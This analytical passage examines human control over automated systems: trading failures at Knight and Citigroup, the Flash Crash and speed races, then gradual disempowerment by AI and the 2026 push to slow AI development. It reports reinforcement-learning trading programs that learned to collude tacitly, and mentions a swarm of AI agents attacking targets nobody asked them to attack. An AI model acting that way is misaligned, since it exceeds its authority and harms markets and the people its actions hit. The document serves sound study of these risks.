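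The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, after about 45 minutes, it had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

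Knight's staff failed the intervention test because they wanted fewer orders and their actions produced more. They had influence over the router but no control. Nobody else had gained control of it, though some traders got better prices because of the error. Knight could presumably have disconnected the router at once, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and it therefore lacked requisite variety, the range of responses needed to match a disturbance.

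Knight had a good deal of oversight on paper. The SEC's market access rule had required brokers to maintain automatic limits on their orders since July 2011, and required their chief executives to certify each year that their controls complied. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but by mistake it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Five months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data, and it had fixed only that fault. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

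### A warning with 711 lines

A person approved the mistaken trades at Citigroup in London. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, which created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

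The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that multiplied the number of units by a reference price. The data feed for that price was down, so the program used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". Another pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

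Automatic controls stopped $418 billion, or 94 per cent, of the original basket. Limits that no trader could override first blocked $248 billion. The execution system then rejected another $7 billion and suspended orders worth $163 billion after they began to trade. A program slowed the rest by spreading the orders over the day, and Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled everything at 9.10, 14 minutes after sending the orders. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

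The human monitors did not catch the error before the trader did. The desk that normally watched such orders was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it phoned colleagues and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team used software that had filtered out all but eight of the relevant alerts. The team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders and followed up four hours later. The trader found the error by looking at a different screen, which showed that the bank had sold far more than expected.

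Counting overrides would have been misleading here. The trader overrode hundreds of warnings with one click, which looks like strong human control, but did not get the intended trade. The limits that the trader could not override reduced the trader's authority and gave the bank more control over its risk. Citigroup could have had more of this protection, because its New York desk had limited the value of a whole basket since 2013 but its London desk had not. The bank had also loosened a control on price movements from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

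The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33.9 million. By then, the bank had changed its controls, restoring the 5 per cent setting four days after the error and adding a basket limit a week later.

### The Flash Crash

Neither Knight nor Citigroup could simply take its trades back. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows more clearly what a market can reverse. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises at length the American regulators' joint report on their investigation.

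Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The group's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders had exchanged 10,000 contracts in that minute, it would try to sell about 900, and if they had exchanged 30,000, about 2,700.

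Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but on this occasion it didn't. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and seldom hold anything for long, bought some of the contracts and then began passing them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200. The extra volume led the fund's program to sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the group had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, partly by hand.

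The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The fund group controlled its proxy metric, a share of trading volume, but no longer controlled the price it received. Its program kept selling until about 2.51 p.m., while the price was rising, so the recovery didn't depend on the seller stopping. This is fairly good evidence that the five-second pause helped by giving buyers time to return. But it is only one case, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause.

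Trading in individual shares remained disrupted after the pause. Many market-makers' programs had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether it was safe to restart. Some market-makers went back to trading by hand but could handle only a few securities. With few genuine offers left, some market orders were filled at placeholder prices that market-makers had never expected anyone to accept, such as a penny or $100,000 a share.

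### What a market can reverse

By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to normal. The main indices were down more than 4 per cent just before the crash and closed down about 3 per cent. If they would otherwise have stayed at their pre-crash level, none of the crash's losses remained at the close.

Completed trades were harder to reverse. The exchanges and an industry regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40 p.m. Suppose an investor had left an instruction to sell her $80 shares if the price dropped sharply, and they sold for $40. That was only 50 per cent below the 2.40 p.m. price, so her trade stood. Half an hour later the shares were worth $80 again, and she had lost $40 on each.

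Cancelling a trade can also do harm. If a firm bought shares at $20 in the crash and sold them at $70 a few minutes later, cancelling only the purchase would leave it owing shares it no longer had. Some firms told investigators that they considered this risk, among other factors, when deciding whether to keep trading. The power to reverse trades may therefore have discouraged firms from buying when the market most needed buyers. The SEC later approved clearer rules so that firms would know in advance which trades exchanges could cancel.

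Even if an exchange gave the investor back her $80 shares, she would still have missed the holiday she cancelled when she thought she had lost half her savings.

### Circuit breakers and kill functions

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. The existing market-wide circuit breakers did not trip during the May 2010 crash. Within five weeks, the SEC approved new ones for individual shares in the S&P 500. These paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five minutes.

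The crash is evidence that the effect of a pause depends on who stops trading. Buyers had time to return when the exchange stopped all trading in the E-Mini, but when market-makers stopped their own programs one by one, other people's orders kept arriving with nobody to fill them. An advisory committee concluded that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

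In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading for 15 minutes if prices fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if they fell 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Investors may have rushed to sell before the market shut, which would have made the fall worse. But Chinese shares were under pressure anyway, so this case can't prove that the circuit breaker caused the selling.

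A kill function lets a firm or an exchange cancel all of a firm's waiting orders at once. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. A kill function can stop a loss from growing, but it can't undo purchases the firm has already made. If Knight had traded at a steady pace and stopped after five minutes instead of 45, it would still have traded some 44 million shares by mistake, a ninth of the actual number.

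Somebody also has to realise that the trading needs to be stopped. Citigroup's trader saw the strange figures at 9.07 but needed several attempts to cancel the orders, and finished at 9.10 and 30 seconds. Knight's staff saw their positions grow from the opening of the market but took about 45 minutes to stop the router. A limit that blocks orders automatically doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but it has to be set at a sensible level. Citigroup's limit was $2 billion per order, which the FCA considered too high to be effective. A regulator could test these controls by sending a firm's system absurd orders in a simulated market, on a date the firm doesn't know, and measuring how long the firm takes to stop them.

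### Races for stale prices

Firms compete for out-of-date offers on a much shorter timescale. Ordinary exchange data include only the orders that succeeded, so researchers could not see who lost these races. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to accept or cancel an offer.

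They found about one race a minute, or 537 a day, for the average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British firms. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. The races took up 0.043 seconds of each company's trading day but accounted for 22 per cent of the value traded.

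The average race was worth only about £2. The winnings were equivalent to a tax of 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) on all trading outside races, or 53p on a £10,000 trade. Investors effectively paid a spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading about 17 per cent cheaper. They estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide, but this figure is the least certain because their data came from one exchange.

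Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. Other firms made 58 per cent of the offers that racers accepted, so money flowed mainly from slower firms to faster ones.

A firm in this position can leave the races and make money another way, but it can't slow down alone without giving up the winnings. Suppose two firms compete for prizes worth £10 million a year, and each can spend £3 million on a faster connection. If neither buys it, they share the prizes and make £5 million each. If only one does, it wins every race and makes £7 million, while the other makes nothing. If both do, they share the prizes again but make only £2 million each. Whatever its rival does, each firm is £2 million better off buying the connection. Yet each would gain £3 million from a collective exit in which both gave up the connection, much as the pupils would gain from closing their app.

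### Slowing the market down

An exchange could end most races by switching to frequent batch auctions, in which it collects orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. When news makes a share worth £10.05, the market-maker usually has time to cancel its £10.01 offer. If it doesn't cancel in time, rivals who want the share have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards £10.05. Being a few millionths of a second faster helps only if the news arrives just before the batch closes.

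The 17 per cent saving is an estimate, and nobody has measured it in a real market that made such a change. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches for many years, eventually every five seconds, before moving to continuous trading in March 2020. This shows that a large market can run on batches, and the exchange's decision to abandon them is only weak evidence against the much shorter batches that economists now propose.

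Some exchanges use a speed bump, a short delay on incoming messages. IEX, an American exchange the SEC approved in 2016, delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This gives IEX time to update orders whose prices follow the wider market before a faster trader can trade at the old prices. The delay protects ordinary limit orders less, because messages cancelling them are delayed too.

A single exchange also has limited power to slow the market. Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues that trade American shares, so firms that dislike one exchange's rules can send their orders elsewhere. Exchanges also sell fast data feeds and space beside their computers to the firms that race, which gives them a reason to keep the races going. A regulator could change the rules for all exchanges at once, but as of 2021, Aquilina and colleagues saw no broad agreement among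 regulators about whether to intervene.

### Algorithms that learn to hold back

The programs at Knight and Citigroup followed fixed instructions. Firms are beginning to use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn the most. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that works this way. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested in simulation whether such programs would compete with one another.

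A simple example shows what they were looking for. Two traders know that a share priced at £100 is worth £112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by £1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to £108, and each makes £4 × 4,000, or £16,000. If they hold back and buy 3,000 each, the price rises only to £106 and each makes £18,000. But each is tempted to cheat, because a trader who buys 4,500 while the other buys 3,000 makes £20,250 and cuts the other's profit to £13,500. Other investors lose when the two hold back, partly because a price of £106 is a worse guide to the share's true value than £108.

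In the main simulations, two programs traded repeatedly against a market-maker, a trader who bought and sold at random, and investors who paid attention to the price but not to news. Each program kept a table with an estimated value for each size of order in each situation. It did not know how the market worked or that a rival existed. After each trade it updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation)

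Here *α* was 0.01, so each trade changed the estimate only slightly, and *ρ* was 0.95, so the program gave profit in the next period almost as much weight as profit in this one. If the old estimate was 100, the profit 3 and the best estimate for the next situation 100, the new estimate would be 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (3 + 95), or 99.98. At first the programs often chose orders at random, but they did so less and less as they learned.

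The programs traded less aggressively and earned more than they would have if they had competed, though nobody had instructed them to do this and they couldn't communicate. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the price showed whether someone had placed an unusually large order. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a big one. A program that cheated by placing an unusually large order therefore set off a period of competition that hurt it too, much as a human cartel might punish a member who cheats.

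When there was a lot of random trading, the price revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still avoided large orders. Sometimes a large order lost a lot of money through bad luck. The program then gave such orders a low value and rarely tried them again, so it never corrected the value. If a large order did well by luck, the program valued such orders too highly, but it kept placing them and soon corrected the mistake. Dou and colleagues call the earlier mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

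The simulation differs greatly from a real market. The programs knew exactly what each asset was worth, and their behaviour took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during American trading hours, that would take from about three years to more than 8,000 years. At a thousand trades a second, the shortest run would take less than one trading day. In a discussion of the paper, Yang (2025) doubts that firms would train a program for so long or have enough data, and points out that market conditions would change in the meantime.

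Newer methods may weaken the objection about training time. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites work from 2026 in which product-pricing programs learned to charge above competitive prices after much shorter training. But selling products is simpler than trading shares, and faster learning doesn't solve the problem of changing conditions.

Another critic, Brown (2025), rejects the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, arguing that people can't have a secret agreement without an agreement, or do wrong without intent. This is a reasonable point about blame, and courts applying competition law also look for communication or shared intent. It matters less for control. Each firm told its program to make a profit and earned more than it would have under competition. The investing public got less accurate prices, and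 a regulator who wanted competition would have no messages or meetings to investigate.

A regulator could look for the first mechanism by making one program place a large order and checking whether the others then trade more aggressively. Researchers already run similar tests on programs that set product prices. The large-order test would miss the second mechanism, which involves no punishment. To detect it, the regulator would have to estimate how much the firms would have traded if they had been competing, which requires knowing what information each firm had about each share.

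### Scoring trading

The brackets show the grade of the evidence.

| Party and goal | Reversibility | Goal-setting | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader: the trades she intends | Low. She can cancel waiting orders but not completed trades (reasonable) | Medium. She chooses the size and method, within limits the firm sets (reasonable) | Medium. She can trade by hand, but only slowly (caution) |
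| Firm: profit at a risk it has chosen | Medium. Citigroup reset its limits within days, but neither it nor Knight could undo its losses (reasonable) | High, except when software fails, as at Knight (reasonable) | Medium. It can leave the speed races but not slow down within them (caution) |
| Exchange: business in an orderly market | Medium. It can pause trading and cancel some trades (reasonable) | High. It writes the rules for matching orders, with regulators' approval (caution) | Medium. It could use batches or delays but might lose business (caution) |
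| Regulator: fair and orderly markets | Medium. It can change the rules but not undo a crash (caution) | Medium. It got circuit breakers within weeks, while the races continue (caution) | Low. People trading by hand couldn't keep up during the Flash Crash (caution) |
| Investing public: cheap trades at accurate prices | Low. Most bad trades stand (reasonable) | Low. An investor can set her own price limit but not the market's rules (caution) | Medium. She can trade rarely, but still pays the spread when she does (caution) |

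The trader, the regulator and the public have the lowest scores. The trader's low score is mostly harmless, because people want completed trades to be final. A seller who might have to return the money next week couldn't safely spend it. The regulator, however, depends on automated markets much as a household depends on electricity, and that dependence matters most when the markets fail.

The public's position is harder to judge. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the change from human to electronic trading has, on the whole, lowered trading costs. Investors may welcome this, but it improves their welfare without giving them more say. The table also can't show that they have lost control, because it has no scores for the trading floors that computers replaced, where investors also had little say.

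### Control within seconds and control over the rules

A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something she sees, at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin in a London race. She therefore can't control any individual race, and requiring a person to approve each order would either stop the firm from racing or be a formality. Her control has to come from what she decided earlier, such as which orders the program may send and how much it may lose before it stops.

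Those decisions can work well. Citigroup's limits stopped most of a $444 billion mistake that a person had just approved. But people have to keep the limits up to date. Citigroup had more than two years to reconsider the limit it had loosened for the pandemic, and Knight had nine years to delete Power Peg. Neither firm did so, and as a result people at both lost control over a few minutes of trading.

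Control over market rules depends more on who gains from a change than on speed. After the Flash Crash, almost everyone in the market had a reason to want circuit breakers, and the SEC approved them in five weeks. The speed races cost each investor pennies and earn a few firms a great deal, and the exchanges that could end the races sell the equipment used in them. Investors have years to ask for batch auctions, but each would save only 53p, so they have little reason to make the effort.

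## Control by machines, by owners or by nobody

When a courier fails a test of control, her scores alone don't show whether she has lost control to a person, to a machine or to nobody in particular. Some writers on technology believe that technical systems govern whoever is nominally in charge, and others that owners govern other people through machines. A third group thinks nobody governs, because any firm that changed course alone would lose to its rivals.

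### Who or what governs

Winner makes the best case that technical systems are in control. In passages quoted in the blog post *Reframing Technocracy*, he asks whether a society's technical requirements prevail "regardless of the specific character of the men who ostensibly hold power". He describes an order, possible even if machines have no goals, in which politicians and executives keep their posts but follow the requirements of large systems so closely that their choices are an illusion.

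An investigator could test this by studying companies that change their directors. Suppose ten courier companies appoint new directors who want couriers to have steady hours. If, two years later, their couriers' hours are no steadier than those at ten similar companies that kept their old directors, the new directors' wishes made no difference.

The historian Leo Marx, quoted in another post on the same blog, objected that the word "technology" hides relations between people. He wrote that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen". People decide who uses a machine and for what purpose, and they escape responsibility when others blame the machine. On this view, it is misleading to call a platform's cut to its drivers' pay a "human loss of control", because other humans have gained what the drivers lost.

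Winner could answer that reverse adaptation affects owners too. Suppose a courier company's founder wanted to run a friendly local service, but ten years later she cares only about the cost per parcel. The investigator should therefore score both owners and couriers against their earlier goals. Marx's point about responsibility would still hold, because the founder still signs the contracts after her goals have changed.

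*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that competition will lead firms to replace human managers with AI, even though nobody sets out to give up authority, because a firm that refuses will fall behind. Once AI-run firms set the pace, their rivals need more AI to keep up. For example, if one courier company reprices its deliveries every minute and another waits for a manager to review prices each evening, the slower company may lose its customers, although both might have preferred to set prices once a day.

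Each view predicts a different pattern of scores for goal-setting:

| View | People subject to the system | One owner acting alone | All owners acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical systems govern | Low | Low | Low |
| Owners govern | Low | High | High |
| Nobody governs, because owners compete | Low | Low | High |

The last column is the hardest to fill in because owners rarely act together. A monopoly can be studied instead, since it has no competitors. If even a monopoly can't change what its system pursues, then competition isn't what prevents the change.

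On present evidence, feeds and managed work fit the second row, and the races between trading firms fit the third. But the evidence on feeds and work is about goals the owners already had, such as keeping people in an app. It doesn't show that an owner could give up such a goal. If Meta ranked posts by whether users were glad to have read them, and then lost so many users that its shareholders rebelled, that would show Meta had a lot of control over the ranking but little over the purpose of its business. The second row could then describe what a feed does this year, and the third could explain why every large feed competes for attention.

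An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, reorganises relations among people. It rejects stories about both "robot gods" and "their human masters". Markets and bureaucracies give some people power over others without having intentions of their own. This seems right, and it means that somebody may still benefit even when an investigator finds no mastermind.

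### From local losses to a loss for humanity

Owners are human, so control that passes from users to owners has not left human hands. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could still lose control through many small changes, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. Institutions such as firms and states serve people partly because they need people.
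2. AI will reduce that need.
3. Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
4. Once people have lost influence in all three, no outside party can restore it.

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues add that people also influence them without trying, because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers. A government that let its workforce starve would soon run out of money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, accepts a version of this point for culture, which until now could last only if it kept people alive and productive, and agrees that AI could remove that limit.

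States spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need. This doesn't show how a state would treat people if it needed hardly anyone's work, because pensioners can vote and most workers expect to become pensioners. Countries with a lot of oil are a closer comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing wages. Saudi Arabia's rulers have never had to win a national election. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people. But Norway still needs workers, and one country can't settle the question.

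AI could plausibly reduce the need for human workers, but it doesn't follow that people will lose their income or property. Suppose an economy produces £100, of which workers earn £60 and owners receive £40. If AI systems do all the work and own nothing, the whole £100 goes to the owners, who are people. A 50 per cent tax would raise £50 for everybody else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that wealth would become highly concentrated, but that humans would still hold it. An owner could keep her shares even if competition forced her to let AI run her business unsupervised.

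Defenders of the argument can reply that the owner may keep only formal authority. If she can't follow what the AI does with her money, she can't tell whether it is serving her. Firms and government departments will also use AI for their own purposes, which may differ from those of any shareholder or voter. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether AI systems reliably do what their owners want and tell them the truth. If they do, according to a guess in the critical response, a world in which *all* humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The reasoning behind this guess is good. The few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to protect their own power, and they deal with one another often enough to make bargains.

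If that is right, gradual disempowerment would end with owners governing on a global scale. A handful of parties would have high scores and billions of people low ones. Almost everyone would have lost control, even though humanity as a species had kept it.

The change might also begin before AI can replace anyone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams win on speed or cost, but their work reflects their human members' values less faithfully, then work that shapes the economy and culture will drift away from what people value. Their study of conversations with Claude did not test either condition.

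### Do the losses reinforce one another?

A firm that earns more by automating can spend more on lobbying, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to workers. AI-written news and entertainment could make both changes seem normal. These connections are plausible, but how strong they are matters as much as their direction.

Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and every point lost anywhere causes a further loss of half a point elsewhere. The losses of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20 points. If every point lost caused a further loss of 1.2 points, the losses would grow until people had no influence left. Gradual disempowerment on the scale that Kulveit and colleagues fear requires either a very large initial loss or a multiplier (the further loss caused by each point lost) close to or above 1, and nobody knows what the multiplier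 is.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people notice what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers.

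He accepts that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct effect, so resistance doesn't guarantee that people will regain control. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to strengthen the security forces that would face a revolt. A ruler who needs thousands of soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd, but one with automated weapons may not have to. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while institutions still need the people resisting.

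Jedlička also doubts that the same process would unfold everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. These differences make a single worldwide loss of control less likely, although the Party's control over AI does not mean that Chinese citizens control the Party.

### Could anyone restore control?

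Uber drivers who couldn't change the company's decisions could ask a court to change them. Humanity as a whole has no outside party to appeal to, but one part of it could still help the rest, for instance a country that had kept more of its institutions under human control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) measures effective human influence on a conceptual scale from 0 to 1. A low value describes only the state at the time of assessment. Permanent disempowerment also requires that people have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A society could score 0.1 and recover, as societies have recovered from dictatorships.

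*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic about recovery because a slow process gives people time to understand it, and they could use AI to help them respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives reasons for doubt. By the time the harm was clear, people might have lost the skills to run essential services, and a country that removed AI from its armed forces might be unable to defend itself. RAND's end state, in which AI systems alone can settle every choice, would be even harder to leave, though not necessarily impossible.

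### What to watch

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content AI produces, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI become. For the state, they would track how complex legislation is, how far officials rely on AI in law, policy and security, and whether democratic processes still affect outcomes.

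Most of these indicators measure how much AI does rather than whose goals it serves. If AI made 90 per cent of a company's major decisions, the directors might have lost control, or they might be getting what they asked for. Complex laws are ambiguous evidence too, because tax codes were hard to understand long before AI. The most useful indicator is whether democratic processes still affect outcomes, which is close to an intervention test. An investigator could compare places where voters narrowly approved a policy with places where they narrowly rejected it, and check whether their governments then acted differently. If that difference shrank over the years, it would be evidence that voters were losing control, though not that AI was the cause.

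None of the indicators would distinguish rule by a few owners from rule by nobody. Investigators would also need to know how concentrated AI ownership is and whether the owners can change their systems' goals.

### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

AI development is a good test of the claim that nobody governs, because some of the people developing AI have asked to slow it down. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They also said the tools for slowing everyone down do not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

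Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an AI slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments worldwide. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

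Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is Collingridge's dilemma from a developer's point of view. A pause would have been easier in 2023 but less informative. By 2026 researchers knew what to study, but the companies were racing each other.

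According to a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The passage calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

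Anthropic delayed one stage of its work for 42 days, but its other research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day rule Amodei wants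 as a legal minimum would delay it by 126 days. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, but researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

### What the delay says about momentum

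Anthropic's delay, made without a law or an agreement with its rivals, is evidence against the strongest version of the competition view, in which no company can change course at all. It is less clear how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators Anthropic has let in could check how much changed by comparing its plans from before the decision with what it did.

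The estimate of two to three days is weak evidence about competition, because a company with no rivals would probably also have gained only a few days if it had delayed one stage of training and continued the rest of its research. The estimate also doesn't show that the delay failed, because the delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment. To judge whether Anthropic achieved that goal, an investigator would need to know how much safer the next model was than it would have been in November.

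A better test of momentum would be a company that, unlike Anthropic, wanted to stop and couldn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If he doesn't want to pause, the fact that Anthropic hasn't paused doesn't show that it can't.

Competition may still explain why he doesn't want to. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, illustrates the reasoning with rough numbers. Suppose Anthropic believes that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads, and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But every company that considers itself the most careful can make the same calculation, and they can't all be right. The comparison also leaves out everyone slowing down together,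 which might be better than either.

Amodei suggests that one company can change the others. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, competition can make companies more cautious as well as more hasty. But he has an obvious interest in believing this, so an investigator would need to check when rivals adopted each practice and whether they had already planned to.

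For now, each AI company would score high on control over its own training dates and low on control over the pace of the whole industry. How the companies would score if they acted together is unknown. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, which would probably require an international agreement because it would outlast America's lead over China. If companies and governments kept to such an agreement and still couldn't slow AI down, that would be strong evidence for Winner's view, whereas a slowdown would show that competition had been the obstacle.

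The public's row looks different because Anthropic decided for itself whether to delay, for how long and what to do with the time, although Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI. To outsiders, a delay that the company's executives chose looks much like control by owners, even if those executives feel that their rivals leave them little choice.
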